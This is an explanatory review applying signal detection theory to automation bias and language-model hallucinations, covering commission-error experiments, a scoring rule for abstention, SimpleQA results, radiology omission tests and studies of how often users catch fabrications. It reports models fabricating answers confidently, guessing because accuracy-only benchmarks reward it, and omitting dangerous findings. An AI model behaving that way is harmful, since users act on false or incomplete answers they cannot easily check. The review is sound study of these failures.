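Participants received feedback during training but not during the test. Before each aided block, the experimenters told one group how often to expect false alarms and whether the aid would find more or fewer mines. The other group knew only that the aid was imperfect and that its false-alarm rate could be adjusted.

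The informed group trusted the aid more (p = 0.04), but doubling the false alarms had no significant effect on trust in either group. The informed group knew about the increase, so the lack of a measurable drop in trust among participants without feedback does not show that they failed to notice it. After some practice, those participants were right about 84% of images without the aid, so they could have caught some of its errors but could not have been certain of many. Leaving trust unchanged was also reasonable, because the six extra false alarms came with six fewer misses.

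The uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the aid was set to give more alerts, while the informed group's willingness hardly changed. This would happen if the uninformed participants kept accepting about the same proportion of alerts as the alerts became more frequent. They would then have reported some mines that did not exist because the aid had, and they would not have learned of these errors during the test.

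The instructions also misstated the false-alarm rates as 12% and 24% of trials. These were percentages of the images without a mine, and the rates across all trials were 6% and 12%. Participants who believed the stated figures expected twice as many false alarms as they got, but they still trusted the aid more than participants who were given no figures. They may have appreciated being told about the errors, or the aid may have exceeded their expectations, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

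### Following wrong advice

In older research on automation, the closest parallel to an unnoticed fabrication is the commission error, in which a user follows wrong advice from an automated aid. Researchers attribute many of these errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights each. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 map and gauge events.

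Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of error and that the gauges and the map were always right, so they should have followed the instruments rather than the aid whenever the two disagreed.

On average, participants followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one person followed none, and 23% followed all six. The evidence against each instruction was on the same screen. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, describe the rate as approaching 100%, much higher than the original 65%.

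The aid also caused errors when it failed to announce an event. On average, students with the aid failed to respond to 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without an aid did so for only 0.18 of the same six. The aid still helped overall, because its users handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the others.

### How trust can survive a commission error

A student who followed a wrong instruction would often have had no reason to trust the aid less. Skitka mentions performance feedback only for the practice flights, so if the student pressed the button and the flight carried on, the wrong instruction would have looked much like a right one.

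A simple model gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose that a share e of an aid's advice is wrong, that the user notices a share n of those errors, and that the user counts everything else as correct. The aid then appears to be wrong at a rate of

apparent error rate = e × n

In Skitka's experiment, 6 of the 94 instructions were wrong, or about 6.4%. If students noticed every wrong instruction that they did not follow, they noticed about 35% of the wrong ones. The aid would then have seemed wrong only about 2% of the time, so it would have looked 98% accurate when it was 94% accurate.

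The students' own estimates do not fit this model well. When Skitka's team asked afterwards how often the instructions had been right, the average answer was 82%, well below the true rate. The warning at the start may have lowered their estimates, or the errors they noticed may have made a strong impression. Unlimited faith in the aid cannot explain the commission errors, because the students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions even though they thought, on average, that nearly one instruction in five was wrong.

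The differences between individuals are more consistent with the model. Students who thought that the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (r = −0.44). (Skitka's report says at one point that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in its table contradict this.) The negative correlation may arise because suspicious people check more and so avoid errors, or because people who check more discover more of the aid's mistakes and become suspicious. Commission errors were also more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring, which suggests that convenience mattered as well as trust.

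In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka's team told some participants that they must verify every instruction, displayed the word "Verify" beside the instructions for half of them, and had some work in pairs. None of these measures significantly reduced commission errors. Training that explained the typical errors people make with such aids did help, but participants who received it still followed 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training.

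Professional experience does not remove the problem either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied trained pilots in airline-style cockpits. When the pilots described their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Such a memory would give a user even less reason to doubt the aid, because it would seem to confirm the advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that both novices and experts monitor automation too little when they have several tasks, and that simple practice does not fix this.

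Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, measured trust as well as commission errors. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students could click to see the data behind each diagnosis, and the researchers warned them to do so every time. The researchers expected a feedback loop in which good advice raises trust, people who trust the aid more check it less, and, if nothing bad happens, they learn that checking was unnecessary. An error without visible consequences would presumably keep this loop going just as correct advice does.

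Some of the evidence fits. Students worked with the aid for two hours, and their trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks if the aid had made no errors. Students who received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning trusted it less. They could hardly have missed the error, because a wrong repair left the alarm light red and forced them to control the system by hand. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of the 44 students who had also received one early on accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Whether students had first received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses made no significant difference to commission errors. This is evidence against a loop that steadily gains strength, though the groups were small.

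Even students who checked the data could fail to notice the error. Of the 11 who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the data they needed. The other 5 had opened all of it, but 4 of them apparently had not properly taken it in. A record that someone opened the evidence therefore does not prove that they evaluated it.

Among the students who had worked for two hours without a failure, trust fell sharply after the final error. But 19 of those 22 students had rejected the wrong diagnosis, so the average mostly reflects people who had caught the error. The simulation ended once each student made a decision, so the three who accepted the diagnosis never saw whether the alarm stayed red. If they had carried on with no sign of trouble, their trust might have kept rising, but the experiment did not test this.

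## Is a hallucination a false alarm, a miss or another kind of error?

The wrong instructions in Skitka's flight task are hard to classify as either misses or false alarms. The aid had detected and reported a real event, but following its instructions meant doing the wrong thing. Hallucinations are similarly hard to classify. In terms of the model's choice between answering and abstaining, they most resemble false alarms. For the user, they can be more like misses, because nothing in the answer prompts a check.

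### The case for calling it a false alarm

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, treat hallucination as a detection problem in which the signal is sufficient evidence to justify an answer. A model that answers without such evidence gives a false alarm, and a model that abstains despite having it commits a miss. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but it separates two causes of error that an error count alone can't distinguish. A model may be unable to tell when it has enough evidence (low sensitivity), or it may answer even when the evidence is weak (a lenient criterion).

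"Sufficient evidence" is hard to observe, so the signal is easier to define as the model's best answer being right. This definition also covers questions that the model answers wrongly even though an answer exists, such as Kalai's birthday.

| | Best answer is right | Best answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers | Correct answer (hit) | Hallucination (false alarm) |
| Model abstains | Needless abstention (miss) | Justified abstention (correct silence) |

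There is also a mathematical link between generating text and detecting errors. A language model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can turn it into a yes/no detector of valid statements by choosing a cut-off. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this detector on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that, approximately,

share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of statements the detector misclassifies

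The approximation is good when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. They also follow no pattern, so a model that never saw a person's birthday in training has no way to tell the right date from the others. According to the same analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

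This is a limit on sensitivity, and it applies only to models that have had only their initial training. Developers can still teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from stored answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

### When answering pays

If low sensitivity makes some errors unavoidable for a model that always answers, the criterion determines how many of them reach the user. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule that would set the criterion openly. The test states a confidence threshold t, and the model receives

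- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for abstaining
- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering scores better on average when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the term pt cancels from both sides to leave p > t, so answering scores better than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds t.

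With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 points; the formula gives 3.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. With t = 0, a wrong answer loses nothing, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues observe. Most tests work this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave even partial credit for answering "I don't know".

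The rule has the same form as the earlier inequality for responding to an alert, where the costs of the two possible mistakes determined how likely the alert had to be true. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version that awards 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so the expected score for answering is p − t. It cautions that such a rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that the model's confidence matches its actual chance of being right. For example, a model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time would answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.15 points per question under the rescaled rule.

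### Models with a measurable criterion

The comparison with alarms is useful mainly if models have something like an adjustable criterion, and there is evidence that they do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, tested models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Asked in the ordinary way, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When the instructions gave credit only for correct answers and encouraged guessing, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. The model was the same and presumably had the same information to draw on, so this looks like a nearly pure shift of criterion.

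The two runs also allow a rough estimate of how often the model would have been right when it abstained, which normally can't be observed. The table is based on the assumption that every question the model answered correctly in the ordinary run was also one it answered correctly when guessing. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| GPT-5-mini, asked in the ordinary way | Best answer is right | Best answer is wrong |
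| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Abstained | 5.8 | 57.4 |

On these assumptions, the model had a d′ of about 1.25 and a criterion near neutral. It could partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but far less well than the alarm in the earlier worked example (d′ of 2.6). About 43% of its answers were right, which is the equivalent of an alarm's PPV. That share fell to 22% when the model guessed at almost everything. SimpleQA is a hard test, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

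OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed its behaviour when told to guess, because it almost always guessed anyway. It was wrong on 76.8% of questions in the ordinary run and 79.3% when told to guess. Its accuracy in the ordinary run was 20.6%, so it would beat GPT-5-mini on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy, despite making more than three times as many errors.

Larger models also adjusted their criterion too little when the stakes rose. In February 2026, the researchers put the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how much abstaining was worth. All four abstained more as the relative penalty for errors rose. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

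*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated the confidence threshold at which Google's Gemma 27B answers when nobody specifies one. The model was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, that is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points, less than a right answer earns. This might suit a pub quiz, but a patient asking about a drug interaction would presumably want a much larger penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting an invented acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. They also note that users rarely specify a threshold, so a model usually has to apply one without information about how serious an error would be.

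Moving the criterion in the other direction, so that the model abstains more often, also loses some right answers. The researchers tried a simple remedy in which a model generates two answers, compares them and abstains if they disagree. Judging from GPT-5's scores, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A designer who raises an alarm's threshold makes a similar trade-off, although comparing two answers may also give the model more evidence and so improve its sensitivity.

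### Omissions are closer to misses than abstentions are

An abstention is a miss in terms of the model's performance if the model has the right answer but does not give it. For the user, an omission is more like a miss, because information left out of an answer is as hard to notice as a smoke detector's failure to sound, while an abstention is easy to see.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured omissions of this kind. He wrote templates for 64 radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding that nobody had asked about, such as air trapped around a collapsed lung. Four models received each case with three different instructions. Two other language models judged whether each response mentioned the dangerous finding.

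| Model | Asked for all significant findings | Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule | Told to report only the nodule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Shin answers the objection that the models only did as they were told by arguing that instructions cause the same failure in people, who may overlook a person in a gorilla suit while counting basketball passes. This defends the parallel with human attention but doesn't settle whether the user would call the silence an error. A doctor who forbids the model to mention anything else has little reason to complain. The middle column is more worrying, because a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule would surely want to hear about a collapsed lung.

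Shin describes the invention of absent objects as "the opposite error", which fits the pairing of false alarms with misses. But the models' omissions have a different cause from an alarm's misses. An alarm misses an event because the evidence is weak or the threshold is strict. These models could report nearly every dangerous finding, and the wording of the request determined whether they did. In a test with 24 cases, a second, open-ended review by a model recovered every omitted finding. The cases were artificial, and the effect ranged from minimal to complete across the seven models in the wider study, so the percentages are weak evidence about omissions in general.

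### Where the comparison breaks down

Whether an error is a "false alarm" or a "miss" depends on what counts as the signal, and researchers on language models have chosen different signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines a false alarm as a model acting when it should not, which matches the table above. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the signal is an unsafe request and a refusal counts as "yes", so refusing a harmless question is a false alarm. The same refusal would be a miss if the signal were a right answer.

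One could equally treat "I'm not sure" as the alert and an unreliable answer as the event it should signal. A hallucination would then be a miss, because the model should have given a warning and did not. This version may be closest to the user's position, because someone who accepts a confident fabrication acts on the content, which resembles compliance in Meyer's sense, and also takes the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, which resembles reliance. An alarm cannot produce both responses at once, because it either sounds or stays silent. If a hallucination does produce both, discovering it might reduce both compliance and reliance, and the older experiments give no clear basis for predicting which would fall more.

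An alarm gives one signal at a time, but an answer can contain many claims, some true and some false. If a page contained 20 claims, each 98% likely to be right independently of the others, it would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). Kalai and colleagues count a whole answer as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. This makes their proofs manageable, but an answer with one wrong date counts the same as a page of inventions. They later called the division into correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple". A user, however, may distrust one paragraph but keep most of the answer.

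**Open-ended text has no fixed set of events to detect.** Signal detection theory compares trials with a stimulus and trials without one, as *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains for experiments on perception, so someone has to know which trials are which and count them. This works in the SimpleQA test because each question has one reference answer. A summary or a business plan has no such list. Nobody can count the false sentences that a model could have written but didn't, so there is no count of correct rejections from which to calculate a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. The term "hallucination" also covers different kinds of failure. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) includes invented facts, contradictions, confusion about dates and faulty code. He also allows that a summary which leaves out crucial details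 of its source may count as a hallucination, in which case the same error would be both a hallucination and a miss.

An alert directs users' attention to where they can see the truth, whereas a fabricated answer directs attention to its own content and gives users something to act on. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts a well-known early case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real. The lawyers relied on the invented cases instead of looking for real ones. The experiments on commission errors are therefore probably a better guide to hallucinations than those on simple alarms.

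**Checking may take as much work as doing the task.** Participants in the alarm experiments could usually check by glancing at a gauge or giving up a few points for a second look. Suppose a share h of answers is false, accepting a false one does harm L, and a check takes effort C, measured in the same units as L, and always finds the error. Checking every answer is worthwhile only if h × L > C. If 8% of answers are false, L must be more than 12.5 times C. This condition is easy to meet when a check is a glance, but hard when verifying a summary means reading the 40-page report it was supposed to replace. In practice, a check may also miss the error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that such errors are hard to detect when the model sounds confident or the user lacks expertise, and people often ask because they lack expertise.

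A fabrication can hide an omission. An alarm cannot produce a false alarm and a miss in the same case, because the event is either absent or present. A model's answer can contain both errors in one sentence. Suppose a lawyer asks for the leading case on a point of law, and the model invents one. The answer reports a case that does not exist and omits the real one, and the omission is harder to notice because the invented case takes the real one's place. If the lawyer discovers the error and deletes the invented case, the real one is still missing.

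### The user as a second detector

The comparison with alarms leaves out much of the user's role. The model first either answers or declines to answer. The user then decides whether to believe the answer, which is a separate detection task in which the event is a false answer and "yes" means suspecting it. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) takes a similar approach, applying measures of sensitivity and bias to the users of a recommender system that explains its suggestions. Shin also includes the user, describing the model and its human overseer as "two attention gates in series".

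On this account, two failures occur when a user accepts a fabrication. The model gave an answer it should have withheld (a false alarm in the first table), and the user did not recognise that the answer was fabricated (a missed error).

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let h be the share of answers that are false, q the share of false answers that the user notices, and f the share of true answers that the user wrongly suspects. Then

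perceived error rate = hq + (1 − h)f

The earlier formula for unnoticed errors, e × n, is the special case in which users never suspect a true answer. This example uses 1,000 answers, with h = 8%, q = 25% and f = 5%.

| | False answers | True answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suspects an error | 20 | 46 | 66 |
| User accepts the answer | 60 | 874 | 934 |

The user thinks that 6.6% of the answers are wrong, which is close to the true 8% only by coincidence. Errors that the user caught make up only 2% of all answers, and the other 4.6% are correct answers that the user wrongly suspected. The user also accepted 60 false answers, or 6% of the total. In a survey, this user's estimate of how often the model was wrong would seem reasonable, even though the user missed three-quarters of its errors.

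The formula can also be written as f + h(q − f), so q − f determines how much the perceived error rate changes when the real one does. In the example, q − f is 20 percentage points, so each extra percentage point of real errors adds only 0.2 points to the perceived rate. If q and f were equal, the user would be suspecting answers at random, and the perceived rate would stay the same however many errors the model made.

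| Invented scenario | h | q | f | Answers that seem wrong | Accepted falsehoods, as a share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 8% | 25% | 5% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Twice as many false answers | 16% | 25% | 5% | 8.2% | 12.0% |
| More false answers, but more plausible ones | 12% | 10% | 5% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| A warier user who is no better at telling | 8% | 50% | 16.6% | 19.3% | 4.0% |
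| A user who recognises every error | 8% | 100% | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |

A model that makes 50% more errors can seem more reliable than the original if its errors are more plausible. The last row approximates the alarm experiments that gave feedback after every trial, where perceived error rates could hardly differ from actual ones. In the fourth row, the user's sensitivity stays at the original value (a d′ of about 0.97) and only the criterion changes, as it might after a general warning to be careful. The user catches twice as many falsehoods but suspects more than three times as many true answers. Better knowledge or better checking tools could raise q without raising f.

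The model simplifies a good deal. It assumes every error is equally likely to be noticed, although a contradiction of a document on the user's desk is much easier to spot than an invented court case. It also ignores severity, even though Müller's participants judged errors partly by the danger they posed. Finally, it leaves suspicions unresolved. If the user in the original example looked up all 66 suspected answers and always found the truth, the 46 true ones would be cleared and the 20 false ones confirmed. The perceived error rate would then drop to 2%, a quarter of the real one, so a user who checked every suspicious answer would think the language model more accurate than it is.

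## How often do users notice a hallucination?

People can't report the hallucinations they failed to notice, so surveys are a poor way to measure how many they catch. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Some of the 18% may also have encountered hallucinations without noticing. Among those who had experienced hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, which would not help them spot a well-written fabrication.

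Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which answers are false. The results vary widely, and much seems to depend on whether participants have to judge accuracy or finish some other task.

### When researchers ask people to judge accuracy

In 2024, Mahjabin Nahar and four colleagues asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of genuine answers, answers with minor hallucinations and answers with major ones. Participants rated the genuine answers highest and those with major hallucinations lowest. A warning that the content might be inaccurate helped them tell the false answers from the genuine ones.

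*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether web search results help too. The researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, models released in 2023 and 2024, write genuine and false answers to general questions, and checked by hand that the false ones were wrong. Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). One group saw only the questions and answers, a second also saw three fixed Google results for each question, and a third had to run their own search and upload a screenshot of it.

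| Group | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination | Gap between genuine and minor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

These average ratings don't give the share of hallucinations that people noticed, but people without search results rated minor hallucinations almost as accurate as genuine answers. Search results roughly doubled the gap by lowering the ratings of false answers without lowering those of genuine ones, which looks like better sensitivity and not just general suspicion.

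About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, but minor hallucinations still scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. Participants who saw search results had a lower opinion of the models overall, presumably because they found more errors. The experiment can't show how often people would search if they weren't required to.

### When people have a task to finish

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a quiz of 30 difficult multiple-choice questions. Seventy-six students worked alone, and 120 had a simulated chatbot, whose answers the researchers had prepared with commercial chatbots around the turn of 2024. It gave 21 correct answers and 9 false ones, each pointing to a wrong option. The researchers told students that they were testing a chatbot's usability and asked them to get the best grade they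 could. They did not ask students to look for errors, though students rated each response and their trust in the AI before choosing an option. After every question, students learned whether they had answered correctly.

Students using a neutrally worded chatbot chose its false answer on 25% of trials, and those using a politely worded one did so on 20%. These must be shares of all 30 questions, because otherwise they don't fit the quiz scores. Since 30% of the answers were false, students accepted about 83% of the false answers from the neutral chatbot and 67% from the polite one.

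Pak and colleagues also calculated each student's sensitivity and bias, and concluded that students could distinguish true from false answers fairly well and were slightly cautious. But their published values match what the formulas give when the inputs are shares of all 30 questions. The table shows both measures recalculated from the group averages. "Yes" means that the student accepts the answer, so a negative criterion, c, means a readiness to accept.

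| Chatbot | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 91% | 83% | 0.40 | −1.17 |
| Polite | 89% | 67% | 0.77 | −0.82 |

On these figures, students were poor at telling true from false and very willing to accept both. The polite chatbot's advantage remains after the correction, but politeness may not be the cause. The only polite false answer printed in the paper ends with a remark that the matter deserves "further inquiry", a hint of doubt that the neutral version lacks.

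Accepting nearly every answer was reasonable, because the chatbot was right 70% of the time and students without it got only 39% of the questions right. Students with the chatbot scored 68% or 69%, slightly less than if they had always followed it, so their own judgement added nothing on average. A rejected answer also does not prove that the student noticed an error, since some students may have known the right answer or guessed.

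Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, gave participants even less reason to think about errors. In spring 2023, ninety people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. For the last of five comparisons, the researchers picked a car that the tool tended to get wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. The tool gave its cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the figure with them folded down.

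On that comparison, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, against 47% of those using the language model. Of the 51 people using the model, the 24 who chose correctly had all received accurate answers, in many cases because they had worded the question differently or asked several smaller ones, so the 47% overstates how many noticed the error. The other 27 received the wrong answer and acted on it, and none of them asked the model again about the doubtful figure. Nothing in the data suggests that anyone noticed the error, though with so few people the true rate of noticing could be as high as about 10%. People also rated the model's results and those of ordinary search as equally reliable.

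In a second experiment, 120 people did similar comparisons with a tool built on the older GPT-3. Some saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and others also saw the remaining numbers in green. On the comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% with red and green. Highlighting worked mostly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people with highlighting who started with one question covering both cars, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up when the model was likely to be wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was likely to be right. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 did so on either comparison.

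That is probably close to the best that highlighting can do. The researchers had given the model correct measurements for everything except the first query on the last comparison, so the red numbers appeared where they should and asking again gave the right answer. Even then, about half of the people who saw the warnings didn't follow them up. In ordinary use, a model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer and may repeat the error when asked again.

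People can miss most errors even when they are responsible for checking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements, which is a little surprising because a false statement is there on the page to be read.

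### Doubting, checking and using an answer

A person who acts on a false answer may never have doubted it. But they may also have doubted it and not bothered to check, or checked it and missed the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review the evidence on these possibilities and separate three things that studies often run together:

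- scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking
- verification, which is checking it against another source, successfully or not
- reliance, which here means letting the answer affect a decision (the sense used in research on language models, not Meyer's)

A user may reject an answer on instinct without identifying an error, or suspect an answer is wrong and use it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who inserted plausible misinformation into a model's responses while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The people who depended most on the model copied whole paragraphs, didn't read the task properly at the start, and sometimes accepted misinformation despite hesitating over it.

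Of the 18 studies in the review's table, ten, including the quiz by Pak and colleagues, examine only the last step, reliance. Six others examine reliance and verification, and two examine reliance and scepticism, so none examines all three.

Noticing an error is closer to scepticism and verification than to reliance, so how often people reject false answers is only a rough guide to how often they notice them. Researchers measuring reliance count it as a success when a student picks a different option from the chatbot's, but the student may still think the chatbot was right. They count it as a failure when an employee pastes in an answer she suspects is wrong, though her trust may already have dropped.

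The distinction may also explain why warnings seem to work in some studies and not in others. In Nahar's 2024 experiment, a general warning improved people's ratings. But Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source in advance made people more sceptical of it in general, but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. People rating accuracy are already evaluating the answer, so a warning only has to make them stricter, whereas people making a diagnosis must also decide to stop and check. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies differed in many ways besides the task.

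More specific information looks more promising than a general warning. According to the review, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three domains. Such a description helps users identify which answers to check, as an alert directs an operator to a gauge, while a general warning applies equally to every answer. The review found no study that compared how closely people scrutinize riskier and safer kinds of content within one design, so it is unclear whether users are warier of, say, medical dosages or legal citations without prompting.

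### Why fabrications are hard to spot

**Fabrications can be plausible in every detail.** One of the quiz questions asked who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The architect was Julia Morgan, but the false answer named a "little-known Italian immigrant" called Giancarlo Fabbroni. He supposedly worked in secret, remained obscure and died penniless, which would explain why the reader has never heard of him. The answer is internally consistent, so a reader needs to know about Morgan or look the castle up to catch the error.

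In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge answers from several language models in three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers because they were fluent, well organised and had credible-looking citations. The evaluators also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance.

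An explanation may add to the problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a model. Links to sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check, as a source does.

Small errors are harder to find than large ones. The 4Runner figure, for example, was a real measurement of the right car, but with the seats in the wrong position. In the 2025 search experiment, people were also less confident in their ratings of minor hallucinations than of major ones. Participants who said they enjoyed analytical thinking rated major hallucinations lower than others did, but they were no better at recognising minor ones, even though they were more confident in all their ratings.

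People often lack the knowledge to spot the error, and having a chatbot may make it harder for them to realise how little they know. In the quiz experiment, students rated how much they knew about each question's topic before the chatbot answered. Those with a chatbot gave ratings about 40% higher than those without one. The researchers had assigned students at random, so neither group is likely to have known more. The physicians' results suggest that expertise doesn't guarantee detection, but people who overestimate their knowledge have less reason to look anything up.

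Checking also uses up the time that the tool saves. In the first car experiment, an average comparison took 3.4 minutes with ordinary search and 1.6 minutes with the language model. A person who used the model and then repeated the whole comparison with ordinary search would need about 5 minutes, which is longer than using search alone. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes much less time than doing the task, or if people can tell which answers need it.

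Users can leave hallucinations in a text even when they have the evidence to correct them. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to correct a model's answers to workplace questions, with the source document available. Hallucinations still significantly lowered the quality of the finished text. Features designed to make people think first, such as having them write their own answer before seeing the model's, improved quality overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

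Users who miss an error at first may be less likely to notice it later. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two experiments, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people chose a medication after reading standardised information and a reply from an AI. More severe hallucinations led to less critical evaluation and more confusion about which claims had come from the AI. A person who remembers a fabricated claim as part of the standardised information has no reason to check the AI's reply again. The effect of severity seems to conflict with Nahar's finding that major hallucinations are easier to recognise, but her participants were rating accuracy, while these people were using the claims to make a decision. The two teams may also have defined severity differently.

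### How often do current models hallucinate?

How often current models hallucinate depends on the questions, the tools the model has and what counts as a hallucination, so no single rate applies. For early chatbots, Pak and colleagues cite estimates of 8% to 27% in 2023 and one of 52% in 2024, which came from programming questions.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 exchanges from real conversations and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 conflicted with facts about the world, 85 with what the user had written, and 9 with earlier parts of the conversation. So about 37% contradicted something the user could see on the screen, and detecting the rest required outside knowledge or a search.

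Access to documents only partly reduces hallucinations. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. These percentages are very rough because each tool gave only 10 to 15 answers.

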